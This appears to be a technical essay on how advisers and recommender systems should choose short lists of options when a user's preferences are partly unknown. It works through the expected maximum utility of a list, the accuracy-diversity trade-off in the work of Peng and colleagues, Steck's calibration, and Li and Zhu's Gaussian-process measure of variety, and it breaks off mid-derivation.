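# Optimality and diversity when recommending several options under unknown preferences

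## Why propose several options instead of the best one?

Advisers often know only part of what the other person wants. An estate agent may know a couple's budget and the longest commute they will accept, but not which house will feel right to them. Planning software can calculate how evenly a map of police districts spreads the workload, but may have no data on which neighbourhoods would object to being split. An adviser in this position can recommend the single option that looks best on the available information, or propose a few and leave the choice to the person who has to live with it.

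Economists, operations researchers and designers of recommender systems (programs that suggest products, films or plans to their users) have studied how to choose such a short list. The obvious method, ranking the options by estimated quality and taking the top few, often works badly. The best list can include an option that should never be recommended alone.

### The set-up

The *adviser* proposes the options and can be a person, an optimisation program, a shop's website or a language model. The *decision-maker* is the person who picks one of them. The number of options proposed, *m*, is usually small. In *Balancing Optimality and Diversity*, Li and Zhu (2024) give the practical reason that a districting or routing problem has far more feasible plans than anyone can inspect, and the people in charge review proposals in a handful of meetings. Their case study is the redrawing of police zones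 in Atlanta.

Each option *a* has a *utility* V(a), a number that stands for how good the option is for the decision-maker, all things considered. The adviser sees only some recorded features of the option, X(a), so Li and Zhu split the utility in two:

$$V(a) = Y(a) + U(a), \qquad Y(a) = \mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid X(a)].$$

Y(a) is the *measured quality*, the adviser's best estimate of the utility based on the recorded features. U(a) is the *hidden part*, the rest of the utility. For a house, Y would reflect price, floor area and commuting time, while U would include the effects of architectural style and the character of the street if the adviser has no data on them. Li and Zhu require only that the adviser lacks the hidden part when drawing up the list, so it could be measurable in principle.

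Given what the adviser knows, the hidden part U averages zero by definition, without any assumption about psychology. If houses with short commutes tended to please people two points more than the adviser had estimated, a correct estimate would already include those two points. U can still be large in either direction for a particular couple and house.

Suppose first that m = 1, so the decision-maker has nothing to choose between. Since the hidden part U(a) averages zero, the expected utility of proposing a is Y(a), however much U(a) varies from person to person. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, note the same thing in their own model, where the value of a set with one member is that member's expected utility. So an adviser who may name only one option should name the one with the highest Y, regardless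 of the uncertainty about preferences.

With two or more options on the list this stops being true. Define the *set value* of a list S as the expected utility of the option that the decision-maker picks from it. If she always picks the best one for her, then

$$\text{set value}(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a \in S} V(a)\Big].$$

Viappiani and Boutilier call this quantity the "expected utility of selection" and also allow for users who make mistakes, which can wait. The decision-maker tends to take an option when its hidden part is high for her and to leave it when that part is low. So although each option's hidden part averages zero, the hidden part of the option she takes usually averages more than zero. This surplus exists only because she had a choice, and the adviser can make it larger or smaller by choosing what goes on the list.

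### Four dishes

For example, a restaurant's adviser must decide what to offer a guest who prefers fish with probability 0.6 and meat with probability 0.4. The kitchen can make four dishes.

| Dish | Utility to a fish lover | Utility to a meat lover | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, the best fish | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| F2, another fish | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
| C, a compromise | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| M, a meat dish | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |

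The expected utility in the last column is the measured quality Y. For F1 it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The hidden part of F1 is +4 if the guest loves fish and −6 if she loves meat, and these cancel when weighted by 0.6 and 0.4.

If the adviser can offer only one dish, it should offer F1. There are six possible pairs if it can offer two. The set value of each pair is 0.6 times the utility of the fish lover's pick plus 0.4 times the utility of the meat lover's pick.

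| Pair | Fish lover gets | Meat lover gets | Set value | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and M | 10 | 8 | 9.2 | 0 |
| F2 and M | 9 | 8 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| F1 and C | 10 | 5 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| F2 and C | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| C and M | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| F1 and F2 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

F1 and F2 are the two best dishes individually, but together they make the worst pair. Adding F2 to F1 doesn't help because a fish lover would take F1 anyway and a meat lover gets no value from either. The best pair includes M, the lowest-ranked single dish. A guest who can choose between F1 and M picks a dish whose hidden part is +4 if she loves fish and +4.8 if she loves meat, an average of 4.32. The measured quality of her pick averages 4.88, lower than the 6 for F1 alone, but the two averages add up to 9.2.

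The last column of the table uses a second measure, the *regret of a set*, which is the utility of the best option available anywhere minus the utility of the best option on the list. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, define it this way for a given utility function, and stress that the choice from the list comes after the utility function is fixed. A fish lover who sees F1 and F2 has a regret of 0, and a meat lover who sees them has a regret of 8, because M was available and the adviser left it off. The probability-weighted average is 3.2. If the adviser has probabilities, minimising expected regret is equivalent to maximising set value, since the best available dish has an average utility of 9.2 whatever the adviser proposes, and expected regret is 9.2 minus the set value. Regret becomes useful in its own right when the adviser has no probabilities,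 because the adviser can still work out how large the regret from a list could be.

Starting with the best single dish and adding a good companion doesn't always give the best pair. It works here, but suppose the chef improves the compromise dish so that both kinds of guest value it at 7. It is now the best single dish, with an expected utility of 7 against 6 for F1. The best pair is still F1 and M, at 9.2, while the best pair containing the compromise (F1 and C) reaches only 8.8. A compromise protects against a wrong guess about the guest's taste, and she needs less of that protection when she can choose between dishes.

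Viappiani and Boutilier give a more drastic example of this with five products. They assign no probabilities and judge every list by its maximum regret, which is the furthest it can fall short of the user's favourite. The best single product has a maximum regret of 0.5. Two other products have maximum regrets of 0.65 and 0.75 alone, but only 0.07 when offered together. Every pair that includes the best single product has a maximum regret of at least 0.45.

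### Leaving the uncertainty to the person who can resolve it

In *Optimal Recommendation Sets*, Price and Messinger (2005) gave an early decision-theoretic statement of this idea in the artificial intelligence literature. They proposed that a recommender system should choose the set of options that maximises the expected value of the user's choice from it. They called the version for options with several attributes "maximization of expected max". On both synthetic and real-world data, their two approximate methods for finding such sets did better than recommending the individually best options. They did not find this surprising, but they had less expected the approximations to come so close to the optimal set.

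Price and Messinger describe the set as a way of passing the remaining uncertainty back to the user. An adviser who must recommend one dish computes the average score of each of the four and takes the largest, which is 6. A guest with a menu knows her own taste and picks the dish she likes best, so the average is taken over each possible guest's highest score. This expected maximum can never be lower than the maximum expectation, and in the restaurant it is higher by 9.2 − 6 = 3.2. The gain doesn't require the adviser to learn anything about the guest, because the menu lets her use her own knowledge.

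The 0.6 may be the adviser's degree of belief that one guest loves fish, or the share of fish lovers among all the guests who will see the same menu. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, take Price and Messinger to be working with the preferences of a group. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the number comes from a different source. A restaurant can estimate the share from its past orders, whereas a planner who will advise one police chief once has to rely on judgement.

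Economists had studied the same structure a quarter of a century earlier, with one person both assembling the options and choosing among them. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) examined how someone ranks "opportunity sets" from which she will later choose a single object. A person with a preference for flexibility ranks a set at least as high as any of its subsets, and she may rank the union of two sets strictly above both. In the dish example, a menu of F1 alone is worth 6 and a menu of M alone 3.2, but the two together are worth 9.2. Someone certain of her future taste would value the joint menu only as highly as the better of the two. As Ahn and Sarver (2013) recount, economists since Kreps have therefore taken a preference for larger menus as a sign that a person expects her own tastes to be uncertain. Rankings of menus alone cannot separate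 how likely a taste is from how strong it is, because only the product of the two enters the set value. Ahn and Sarver add data on what people later choose, which identifies the probabilities.

### Comparing is easier than describing

In the restaurant example, the waiter could instead ask "fish or meat?" and bring one dish, and the result would again be worth 9.2. A list has no advantage over a question when the adviser knows exactly what information it lacks and the decision-maker can provide it. Outside toy examples, both conditions often fail.

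Picking from a list is much easier than describing one's preferences in full. To specify a utility function, a flat-hunter would have to say whether 30 square metres an hour from the centre is better than 20 square metres five minutes away, and then answer many similar questions. Viappiani and colleagues point out that even professionals answer such questions incompletely and inconsistently unless they have training. Li and Zhu assume only that the decision-maker can compare the options in front of her, without putting numbers on them. They cite the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for evidence that people compare concrete alternatives more reliably than they state or quantify their preferences. To find the best of m options, she needs m − 1 comparisons, keeping the winner each time.

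Questions can also mislead. Viappiani and colleagues imagine a student who wants cheap, unfurnished accommodation within ten minutes of the university. A program asks whether she would like a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference, but she answers "apartment" because she thinks apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. Her answer steers the search away from the option that would suit her best, an unfurnished studio five minutes from the campus. She would have recognised this if the program had shown her the studio.

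Users also have preferences that they don't think to mention until they see an example. A shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only standard machines that weigh about three kilograms. She never says that she cares about weight, because she has seen no sign that it could vary.

The same researchers tested whether a more varied display helps. Forty people, most of them students, searched a database of 100 apartments with two versions of a tool. One version showed the six apartments that best matched the preferences the participant had stated so far. The other showed three best matches and three suggestions that might appeal to preferences the participant had not yet mentioned. Afterwards, participants went through the full list and named their true favourite. In the group that began with the six best matches, 45% had found their favourite with that version, and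 80% had found it after switching to the version with suggestions. Practice alone does not explain the rise, because in the group that used the versions in the opposite order, the share fell from 72% to 67%.

This is decent evidence, though from a small sample, that people recognise things they had not described. It is weaker evidence about the value of any single list, because participants used the tool over several rounds. They also stated more preferences when it showed suggestions (5.8 on average, against 4.8 without), so part of the benefit may have come from the program having more information about them.

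The findings also raise a difficulty for the set-up. If people form their preferences while looking at examples, there may be no fixed utility for the list to reveal. Viappiani and Boutilier accept that people often construct preferences this way, and they treat the utility function as a methodological convenience. The definition of set value still works if the adviser can treat a buyer's eventual judgement as uncertain in advance, whether she had always cared about light in the kitchen or began to care when she stood in one. But it requires that a house's utility not depend on which other houses are on the list. If seeing a mansion first makes every cottage look poor, V(a) depends on S, and the expected maximum over the set no longer has a clear meaning.

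## Why is the best set often a diverse one?

The restaurant's best menu paired fish with meat because a second fish dish would have helped nobody. Deciding how many fish dishes to include is harder when the menu has ten places and the kitchen can make dozens of fish dishes that the adviser cannot rank for this guest. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) works out the best number for a simple model. That number depends on how likely the guest is to want fish, how many of the dishes she will eat, and how much better an outstanding dish is than a good one.

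### The model

Options come in types, such as film genres. On a given evening the decision-maker wants exactly one type, and the adviser knows the probability p_t that it is type t. Films of every other type are worth nothing to her. The value of each film of the wanted type is random to the adviser. In the basic version, the adviser knows the distribution of these values but cannot tell one film in a genre from another. The list has m films, and the decision-maker uses the k that turn out best for her. Peng and colleagues call the limit k a *consumption constraint* and write n, rather than m, for the length of the list. The limit k is 1 for someone choosing a film for the evening, and perhaps 5 for a recruiter with time for a handful of interviews.

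The measured quality Y of a film is p_t times the average value of a film in a genre she wants. The hidden part U comes from her mood that evening and her taste for the particular film. All the romance films on a list depend on the same mood, so none of them suits her on an evening when she wants action.

Let h(a) be the total value she can expect from the best k of a films, given that she wants their genre. A list with a_t films of each type t then has

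$$\text{set value} = \sum_t p_t\, h(a_t), \qquad \sum_t a_t = m.$$

When k = 1, this is the expected maximum over the list, as before.

Suppose she wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, values in the wanted genre are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the list has ten places. If she watches all ten films, each romance film adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the set value, however many the list already has, and each action film adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. So the best list is ten romance films.

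If she watches only one film, another romance film helps only when it beats all the other romance films on the list. The best of *a* films has an average value of *a*/(*a* + 1), which is 0.5 for one film, 0.667 for two and 0.75 for three. A tenth romance film raises this average from 0.900 to 0.909, but the gain counts only on the 70% of evenings when she wants romance, so it adds about 0.006 to the set value. A first action film in its place would add 0.15. The adviser should keep replacing romance films with action films until another swap no longer helps, which happens at six romance films and four action films. The set value is then 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.84, compared with 0.636 for ten romance films.

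The best list is mixed in the second case only because each additional item from a genre adds less value than the one before, which does not happen in the first case. The model includes no direct reward for variety.

Peng and colleagues use the contrast to help explain the observed conflict between accuracy and diversity in recommender systems. Designers often judge a system by its *accuracy*, the share of recommended items that the user likes. Accuracy counts every liked item, including those she never uses, so it measures her benefit correctly only if she uses the whole list. In this example, the most accurate list contains only romance films. Replacing some of them with action films lowers accuracy but doesn't leave a viewer who watches one film worse off. Peng and colleagues claim to explain only part of the conflict, which seems right, since real users also differ from the model in other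 ways.

In *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations*, the published version of the paper, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) also simulated viewers between these extremes. They kept the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but a viewer was now equally likely to like or dislike each film in the genre she wanted. With ten places, the best list had six romance films for someone who watches one or two films, and ten for someone who watches five. A viewer who wants romance will like about five of ten romance films, so if she has time for five, she can watch nearly all the ones she likes, and the returns from adding romance films barely diminish. With 50 places, the best list for the viewer who watches five films was again split almost evenly (52% romance). The case for a mixed list therefore depends on the list offering a good deal more than the person can use.

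### Steck's calibrated lists

The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 come from a thought experiment in *Calibrated Recommendations* by Steck (2018), a researcher at Netflix, about a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. He argued that a list of ten recommendations for this user should be about 70% romance and 30% action, and called such a list *calibrated*. He worried that a system trained for accuracy could recommend only romance.

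Later systems have usually treated calibration as an extra goal. According to *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025), Steck compares the genre shares in the user's history with those in the list using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations* (Kaya and Bridge, 2019) presents a ranking formula that adds a weighted calibration term to relevance. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) describes the purpose of calibration as keeping a user's major interests from crowding out the minor ones. This is a good reason to include some action films, but it doesn't explain why the list should have three rather than four.

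Peng and colleagues found an assumption under which three is exactly right. Let the viewer watch one film, and let values in the wanted genre follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Most films are then mediocre, and each further unit of value is rarer by the same factor. The best of a films has an average value of

$$h(a) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1a.$$

This follows from ranking the films from worst to best. The lowest of *a* exponential values averages 1/*a*. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the amounts by which the other *a* − 1 films exceed that value have the same exponential distribution, so the next gap averages 1/(*a* − 1). The average gap keeps growing until the last, which averages 1. The best film's value is the sum of the lowest value and all the gaps.

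The a-th romance film therefore adds 0.7/a to the set value, and the a-th action film adds 0.3/a. The seventh romance film and the third action film each add 0.1. An eighth romance film would add 0.0875 and a fourth action film 0.075, so no swap improves on a list of seven romance films and three action films. This list has a set value of 2.365, compared with 2.929 × 0.7 = 2.050 for ten romance films.

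The argument works for any probabilities. At the best split, the last film of each genre must add about the same amount, since otherwise a swap would improve the list. So p_t/a_t must be about equal across genres, which gives Steck's rule, a_t = p_t m. Peng and colleagues reach the same result by approximating h(a) with a logarithm and maximising the sum of p_t log(a_t). They note that the same mathematics applies to betting, where a gambler with logarithmic utility divides her stake among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

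In this model, the split of the list doesn't change how often the person watches each genre. As long as the list has at least one film of each genre, she watches a romance film on 70% of evenings, and the split affects only how good a film she finds. An even list would not push her towards action. Real behaviour is less tidy, but it still helps to distinguish what a list offers from what people choose. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommendations, warns against mistaking the variety of articles shown for the variety of articles read. Part of the gap between the two disappeared when the audit compared equal numbers of shown and clicked articles, but a mismatch remained.

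### How the best mix depends on exceptional options

Exponential values lead to proportional shares and evenly spread values to a flatter split. To place such results on one scale, Peng and colleagues define *γ-homogeneity*. A set is γ-homogeneous if each type t has the share

$$r_t = \frac{p_t^{\gamma}}{\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}}.$$

A small γ gives a diverse list. At γ = 0, all types have equal shares, and at γ = 1, each type's share equals its probability p_t. As γ grows further, the most likely type eventually fills nearly the whole list.

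The value of γ depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the a-th option of a type adds an amount that shrinks like 1/a^s, so a larger s means faster shrinking. The last option of each type must again add about the same, so p_t/a_t^s must be about the same across types. Then a_t is proportional to p_t^{1/s}, so γ = 1/s. For exponential values, s = 1 and γ = 1. This shortcut also gives the other cases of the paper's Theorem 1, which holds for any fixed k as the list grows long.

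*Finitely many values.* Suppose a film can only satisfy or disappoint, and satisfies a viewer in the right mood with probability q. Then all a films of the wanted genre disappoint with probability (1 − q)^a, which shrinks faster than any power of a, so γ = 0 and the shares become equal. Romance keeps a small lead because it is more likely to be wanted, but the lead doesn't grow with the list. When q = 0.5, each added film halves the remaining risk for its genre. Romance is only 2.3 times as likely as action, so the best list has one or two more romance films than action films, whether it has ten places or a thousand.

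*Bounded values.* Let M be the highest possible value, and let the density of values near M behave like (M − x)^{β−1} for some β > 0. Then γ = β/(β + 1). Uniformly distributed values have β = 1, so γ = 1/2 and the shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. When β is larger, films close to the maximum are rarer, so additional draws keep helping for longer and γ moves towards 1.

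*Heavy tails.* In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a value exceeds x falls slowly, as x^{−α}, so a few options are worth many times the typical one. Peng and colleagues show that when α > 1, γ = α/(α − 1), which is always above 1. For example, γ is 2 at α = 2 and 3 at α = 1.5.

Heavy tails reduce diversity because adding films of a single type keeps raising the value of the best one. With α = 2, the value of the best romance film grows roughly like the square root of the number of romance films, so four times as many films double it. When values have a ceiling, a few films get close to it and the rest add little. With heavy tails, the next romance film might be worth several times the best so far, and the viewer is more likely to be in the mood for it than for an equally exceptional action film.

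The table compares the four cases for a viewer who watches one film and wants romance with probability 0.7. The last column gives the increase in set value over a list of ten romance films.

| Values in the wanted genre | γ | Romance in a very long list | Best split of ten | Set value | Gain over ten romance films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked or disliked, equal chances | 0 | 50% | 6 and 4 | 0.970 | 39% |
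| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 60% | 6 and 4 | 0.840 | 32% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 70% | 7 and 3 | 2.365 | 15% |
| Pareto, α = 2, lowest value 1 | 2 | 84% | 9 and 1 | 4.374 | 10% |

With heavier tails, the best list is less diverse and diversity adds less value. A designer rarely knows the tail of the value distribution, but in these examples misjudging it loses little value. Steck's split of seven and three comes within 2% of the best set value in all four rows, whereas a list of ten romance films falls 9% to 28% short. Calibration therefore looks like a decent rule of thumb here, even where its exact justification fails.

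### Scarce and unreliable types

So far the adviser could not tell the films within a genre apart. Often it can, and it will list the most promising ones first. Peng and colleagues model this by letting the i-th film of a genre satisfy a viewer in the right mood with a probability that falls roughly like i^{−α}. (This α measures how quickly a genre runs out of good films and has nothing to do with the Pareto distribution.)

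Scarcity makes the list more mixed even for a viewer who watches every film on it, because the adviser soon has to choose between a weak romance film and a strong action film. For this viewer, γ = 1/α in the limit of a long list. When quality declines slowly, at α = 0.5, romance gets 84% of the places, and at α = 1 it gets 70%. For a viewer who watches only one film, the first version of the paper gives the genres equal shares whenever α is below 1. When α is above 1, the best shares are the same for both viewers, because quality declines so fast that a viewer will rarely like more than one film in a genre, and it hardly matters how many she has time for. Peng and colleagues consider this range extreme, since even an endless supply of romance films would contain only a finite number that she could expect to like.

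Types can also differ in how reliably they satisfy the people who want them. Let every option of type t satisfy someone who wants that type with probability q_t. The adviser wants to minimise the chance that nothing on the list satisfies her, which is the sum over types of p_t(1 − q_t)^{a_t}. Theorem 3 of the 2023 version states that, as the list grows, the best shares approach

$$r_t \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\log\frac{1}{1-q_t}}.$$

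A type with a lower success probability gets more places, and the probabilities p_t do not affect the split. Suppose the success probabilities are 0.5 for a reliable type and 0.1 for an unreliable one. Each reliable option halves the risk of failure within its type. Each unreliable option cuts the risk within its type by only a tenth, so it takes about 6.6 of them to halve it. To reduce both risks at the same rate, the adviser needs about 6.6 unreliable options for every reliable one, which gives the unreliable type about 87% of a long list.

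An adviser that maximised accuracy would recommend the opposite list, leaving out the unreliable type entirely. If a person wants the reliable type with probability 0.7, an option of that type satisfies them with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and an option of the unreliable type with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

In the published version, Peng and colleagues call the result the "milk and ice cream theorem". More shoppers want milk than ice cream, yet supermarkets give much more space to ice cream. Almost any carton will do for someone who wants milk, but people who want ice cream tend to want a particular flavour, so a shop needs many flavours to satisfy them. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as an illustration, not a test. Shops also consider profit margins and how fast each product sells, which the model leaves out.

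The 87% is also far from the best choice for a short list. With the same numbers, the first four places should all go to the reliable type. A list of ten should have five options of each type, and a list of a hundred should have 83 of the unreliable type.

### How far the results carry

Most of the theorems concern lists that grow without bound, but real lists are usually short. Suppose that a viewer wants comedy with probability 0.9 and action with probability 0.1, and that she likes any film in the wanted genre with probability 0.4. As the list grows, the two genres' shares of the best list become equal. In a short list, however, a fifth comedy reduces the chance that she likes none of the films by 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.047, while a first action film reduces it by only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The best list of five is therefore all comedy, and action first appears when the list has six places.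 An adviser who is fairly sure which type of item the user wants, and who can recommend only a few, should often not diversify.

Convergence can also be slow. In the simulations with declining quality at α = 0.9, the best list of a hundred films for a viewer who watches one and wants romance with probability 0.7 was 63% romance, still far from the limit of one half. For two genres with evenly spread values, however, Peng and colleagues show that the best list of a hundred has shares within three percentage points of the square-root rule for anyone who watches up to 36 of the films. Watching more films multiplies the gain from adding a film to the list by the same factor in both genres, so the best split barely changes.

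The assumption that a person wants one type at a time can be relaxed without changing the best split, at least when she either likes or dislikes each option. Suppose that on some evenings she would be happy with either romance or action, and that any film satisfies her with probability q if she is in the mood for its genre. On those evenings, the chance that none of the m films satisfies her is (1 − q)^m whatever the split, so the split matters only on evenings when she wants just one genre. Peng and colleagues worked this out for two types and left other distributions of value to later research.

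The model also leaves out any liking for variety itself. Peng and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, since a mixed list comes out best even for someone indifferent to variety. They also say that, because of this omission, the model's homogeneous list for a person who uses everything should not be taken as a recommendation. Ten romance films in a row may bore someone who would have picked romance on any single evening.

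Recent papers add this missing element in different ways. In *Diversified Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandits* (2026), a list's variety directly raises the probability that a user chooses an item from it, for a given level of relevance. *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) gives diversity a separate weight and adjusts it to each user. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), based on Netflix data, treats varied viewing as a long-run benefit. It cites earlier findings that people who consume a wider range of things tend to be more satisfied over time. This is a correlation, and satisfied users may simply explore more. If varied viewing does cause satisfaction, the best lists over a year could be more diverse than the best list for a single evening.

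A more basic difficulty is that many options don't fall into types. Maps of police zones, for example, differ by degree, and there are no genres to count. In the published version, Peng and colleagues tested whether their main conclusion holds without types, using data from the book site Goodreads. They represented 200 books and 1,000 users as points on a sphere in ten dimensions, where a book is worth more the closer it is to what the reader currently wants. For each of 206 users with enough recorded books, they took ten of those books as known interests and drew up two lists from the other 190. One list maximised the average value of its books, judged by the ten known interests. For the other, they took each interest in turn and picked the closest unused book.

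They then drew another book from the user's history to stand for her current mood. The first list had the higher average value, but the best book on the second list was better than the best on the first. This supports the claim that the result doesn't depend on having a few separate genres. It isn't evidence of how people behave, because no reader saw either list, and Peng and colleagues calculated the books' values from the same kind of model that produced the recommendations.

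## How can the value of variety be calculated when part of the preferences is hidden?

Two maps of police zones may differ in one neighbourhood or in forty. To value a set of such maps, the adviser needs to know how strongly the hidden part of one map's value is correlated with the hidden part of another's. Li and Zhu model the hidden part as a random function. They published their model in 2024 and replaced its measure of variety in a 2026 revision because the original measure doesn't do what they had claimed.

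### Drawing options from a policy

In this model the adviser doesn't write a list directly. It chooses a *recommendation policy* π, which is a probability distribution over the options, and draws m options A₁, …, A_m from it independently. The decision-maker takes the one with the highest utility, so the adviser wants the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le m}\big(Y(A_i)+U(A_i)\big)\Big].$$

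The expectation averages over the options that come up and over what the decision-maker turns out to like.

Independent draws suit problems with very many options, where repeats are rare and a program that has learned a good policy can keep producing new plans. With only a few options, they waste draws on repeats. Suppose the restaurant's adviser draws two dishes, giving the best fish (F1) and the meat dish (M) a probability of one half each. The guest sees both dishes half the time, and otherwise sees one of them twice. The set value is 0.5 × 9.2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 3.2 = 6.9. The best policy for independent draws puts 60% on F1, 29% on M and 11% on the compromise dish, and reaches only 7.14, compared with 9.2 for a menu of F1 and M.

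### Separating quality from variety

The maximum above mixes measured quality with the hidden part, which makes it awkward to work with. Li and Zhu separate the two by considering only policies whose options all have similar measured quality. Fix a reference level y₀, for example the best quality available, and let δ be a small number such that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i |Y(A_i)-y_0|\Big]\le\delta.$$

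So on average, even the option on the list whose quality is furthest from y₀ is within δ of it. Write μ for the average measured quality of an option drawn from the policy, and Γ_m for the expected best hidden part, E[max U(A_i)]. Li and Zhu's decomposition theorem is

$$\text{set value}=\mu+\Gamma_m+R,\qquad |R|\le 2\delta.$$

The proof starts with any one list that the policy might produce. Let D be the largest distance between y₀ and the measured quality of an option on that list.

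1. The utility of each option, Y(A_i) + U(A_i), is within D of y₀ + U(A_i).
2. Changing every number in a list by at most D changes the maximum by at most D. So the utility of the option she picks is within D of y₀ + max U(A_i).
3. D averages at most δ over all the lists the policy can produce, so the set value is within δ of y₀ + Γ_m.
4. The average quality μ is also within δ of y₀, because no option on a list is further from y₀ than D. Replacing y₀ with μ therefore adds at most another δ to the error.

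These steps work for any distribution of the hidden part, as long as the averages are finite. They also don't require the draws to be independent, so the result also covers a fixed list, with μ as the plain average of its measured qualities.

The error can come close to 2δ. Suppose there is no hidden part, 10% of draws have quality y₀ + δ, and the rest have y₀ − δ. A list of 50 almost certainly contains a good option, so the set value is y₀ + 0.99δ. The average quality is y₀ − 0.8δ, so the error is 1.79δ.

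The *score* of a policy is μ + Γ_m. One policy's score may be 2δ too high and another's 2δ too low, so the adviser can be sure that the higher-scoring policy is better only if the scores differ by more than 4δ. If δ is 0.1 on a ten-point scale, a difference of 0.3 is too small to be sure. An adviser who picks the policy with the highest score also loses at most 4δ compared with the best policy of this kind. These are worst-case bounds, and the error is often much smaller.

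### A random function for the hidden part

The adviser can calculate μ, but Γ_m depends on the options' hidden parts. Each hidden part averages zero, so the averages can't distinguish one list from another. Lists differ in how their options' hidden parts vary together. For example, if two houses are on the same street, a buyer who dislikes the street will dislike both, so the second house doesn't give her a useful alternative.

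Li and Zhu assume that each hidden part follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is 2 points, the hidden part of a house lies between −2 and +2 for about two thirds of buyers. For two houses, the adviser also needs the correlation between their hidden parts, which is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is always the opposite of the other.

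A *Gaussian process* extends this to every option at once. It is a random function U whose values at any finite list of options have a joint normal distribution. One draw of the function represents one possible decision-maker, complete with a hidden part for every house on the market. Since the means are all zero, the covariances determine everything else:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(U(a),U(a')\big)=\sigma^2\kappa(a,a').$$

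The *kernel* κ takes two options and returns the correlation between their hidden parts. A common choice is κ(a, a′) = exp(−distance/h), where h sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. If h is one kilometre, houses 100 metres apart have a correlation of 0.90, houses one kilometre apart 0.37, and houses three kilometres apart 0.05. A small h fits buyers whose preferences vary from street to street, and a large h fits buyers who care about the district as a whole. The choice of kernel can also change which sort of policy is best, sometimes drastically.

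Some combinations of correlations are impossible. If a buyer's feelings about house A are the opposite of her feelings about B, and those are the opposite of her feelings about C, she must feel the same about A and C, so the three houses cannot all be opposites of one another. More generally, the sum of the m hidden parts cannot have a negative variance. Divided by σ², that variance is m + m(m − 1)r̄, where r̄ is the average correlation between two different options on the list. So r̄ cannot be lower than −1/(m − 1), which is −0.5 for three options and −0.11 for ten. A valid kernel must satisfy this limit, and similar limits on weighted sums, for every possible list.

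### Gaussian width

Divide the hidden parts on a list by σ, and they become standard normal variables Z₁, …, Z_m, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with the correlations given by the kernel. The *Gaussian width* of the list is the expected value of the largest:

$$w(a_1,\dots,a_m)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i Z_i\Big],\qquad \Gamma_m=\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(A_1,\dots,A_m)\big].$$

The second formula averages the width over the lists that the policy can produce. A computer can estimate this average by drawing many lists, simulating many decision-makers for each list and recording the best value each time.

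For two options the width has an exact formula. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of Z₁ and Z₂ has mean zero, so the width is half the expected distance between the two. If the correlation is r, the difference Z₁ − Z₂ is normal with variance 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r). The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Putting these together,

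$$w=\frac12\sqrt{2(1-r)}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{\pi}}.$$

Two unrelated options (r = 0) have a width of 0.564. The width falls to 0.178 at r = 0.9 and rises to 0.798 for two perfectly opposed options (r = −1). If σ = 2 points and two houses have equal measured quality, being able to choose between them is worth about 1.13 points to the buyer when they are unrelated and about 0.36 when they are similar (r = 0.9).

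The name comes from geometry. Each option can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 from a common starting point, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to their correlation. Near-copies then almost coincide, unrelated options are at right angles, and opposed options point in opposite directions. The arrowheads are the corners of a shape, and *Mean width of regular polytopes and expected maxima of correlated Gaussian variables* (2015) defines the mean width of such a shape as the expected length of its projection onto a line with a random direction. The expected maximum equals this mean width up to a constant that depends only on the dimension of the space. *The Equality Cases of the Weak Simplex Conjecture* (2026) credits this result to Kabluchko, Litvak and Zaporozhets.

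The number of unrelated hidden tastes limits how much variety can help. If there is only one, such as how much the buyer likes old buildings, all the arrows lie on one line. Two opposed options then reach a width of 0.798, and adding more options cannot increase it. With two unrelated hidden tastes, the width cannot exceed 1.253, however long the list is, and with three the limit is 1.596. These limits are the average length of a random normal vector in one, two and three dimensions. The width cannot exceed that average because each Z_i is the vector's projection onto an arrow of length 1.

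### How much a longer list adds

Whatever the correlations, the width of a list of m options is at most √(2 log m), where log is the natural logarithm. The proof uses *Jensen's inequality*, which for a curve that bends upwards, like the exponential, states that the curve's height at the average is at most the average of its heights. For any s > 0,

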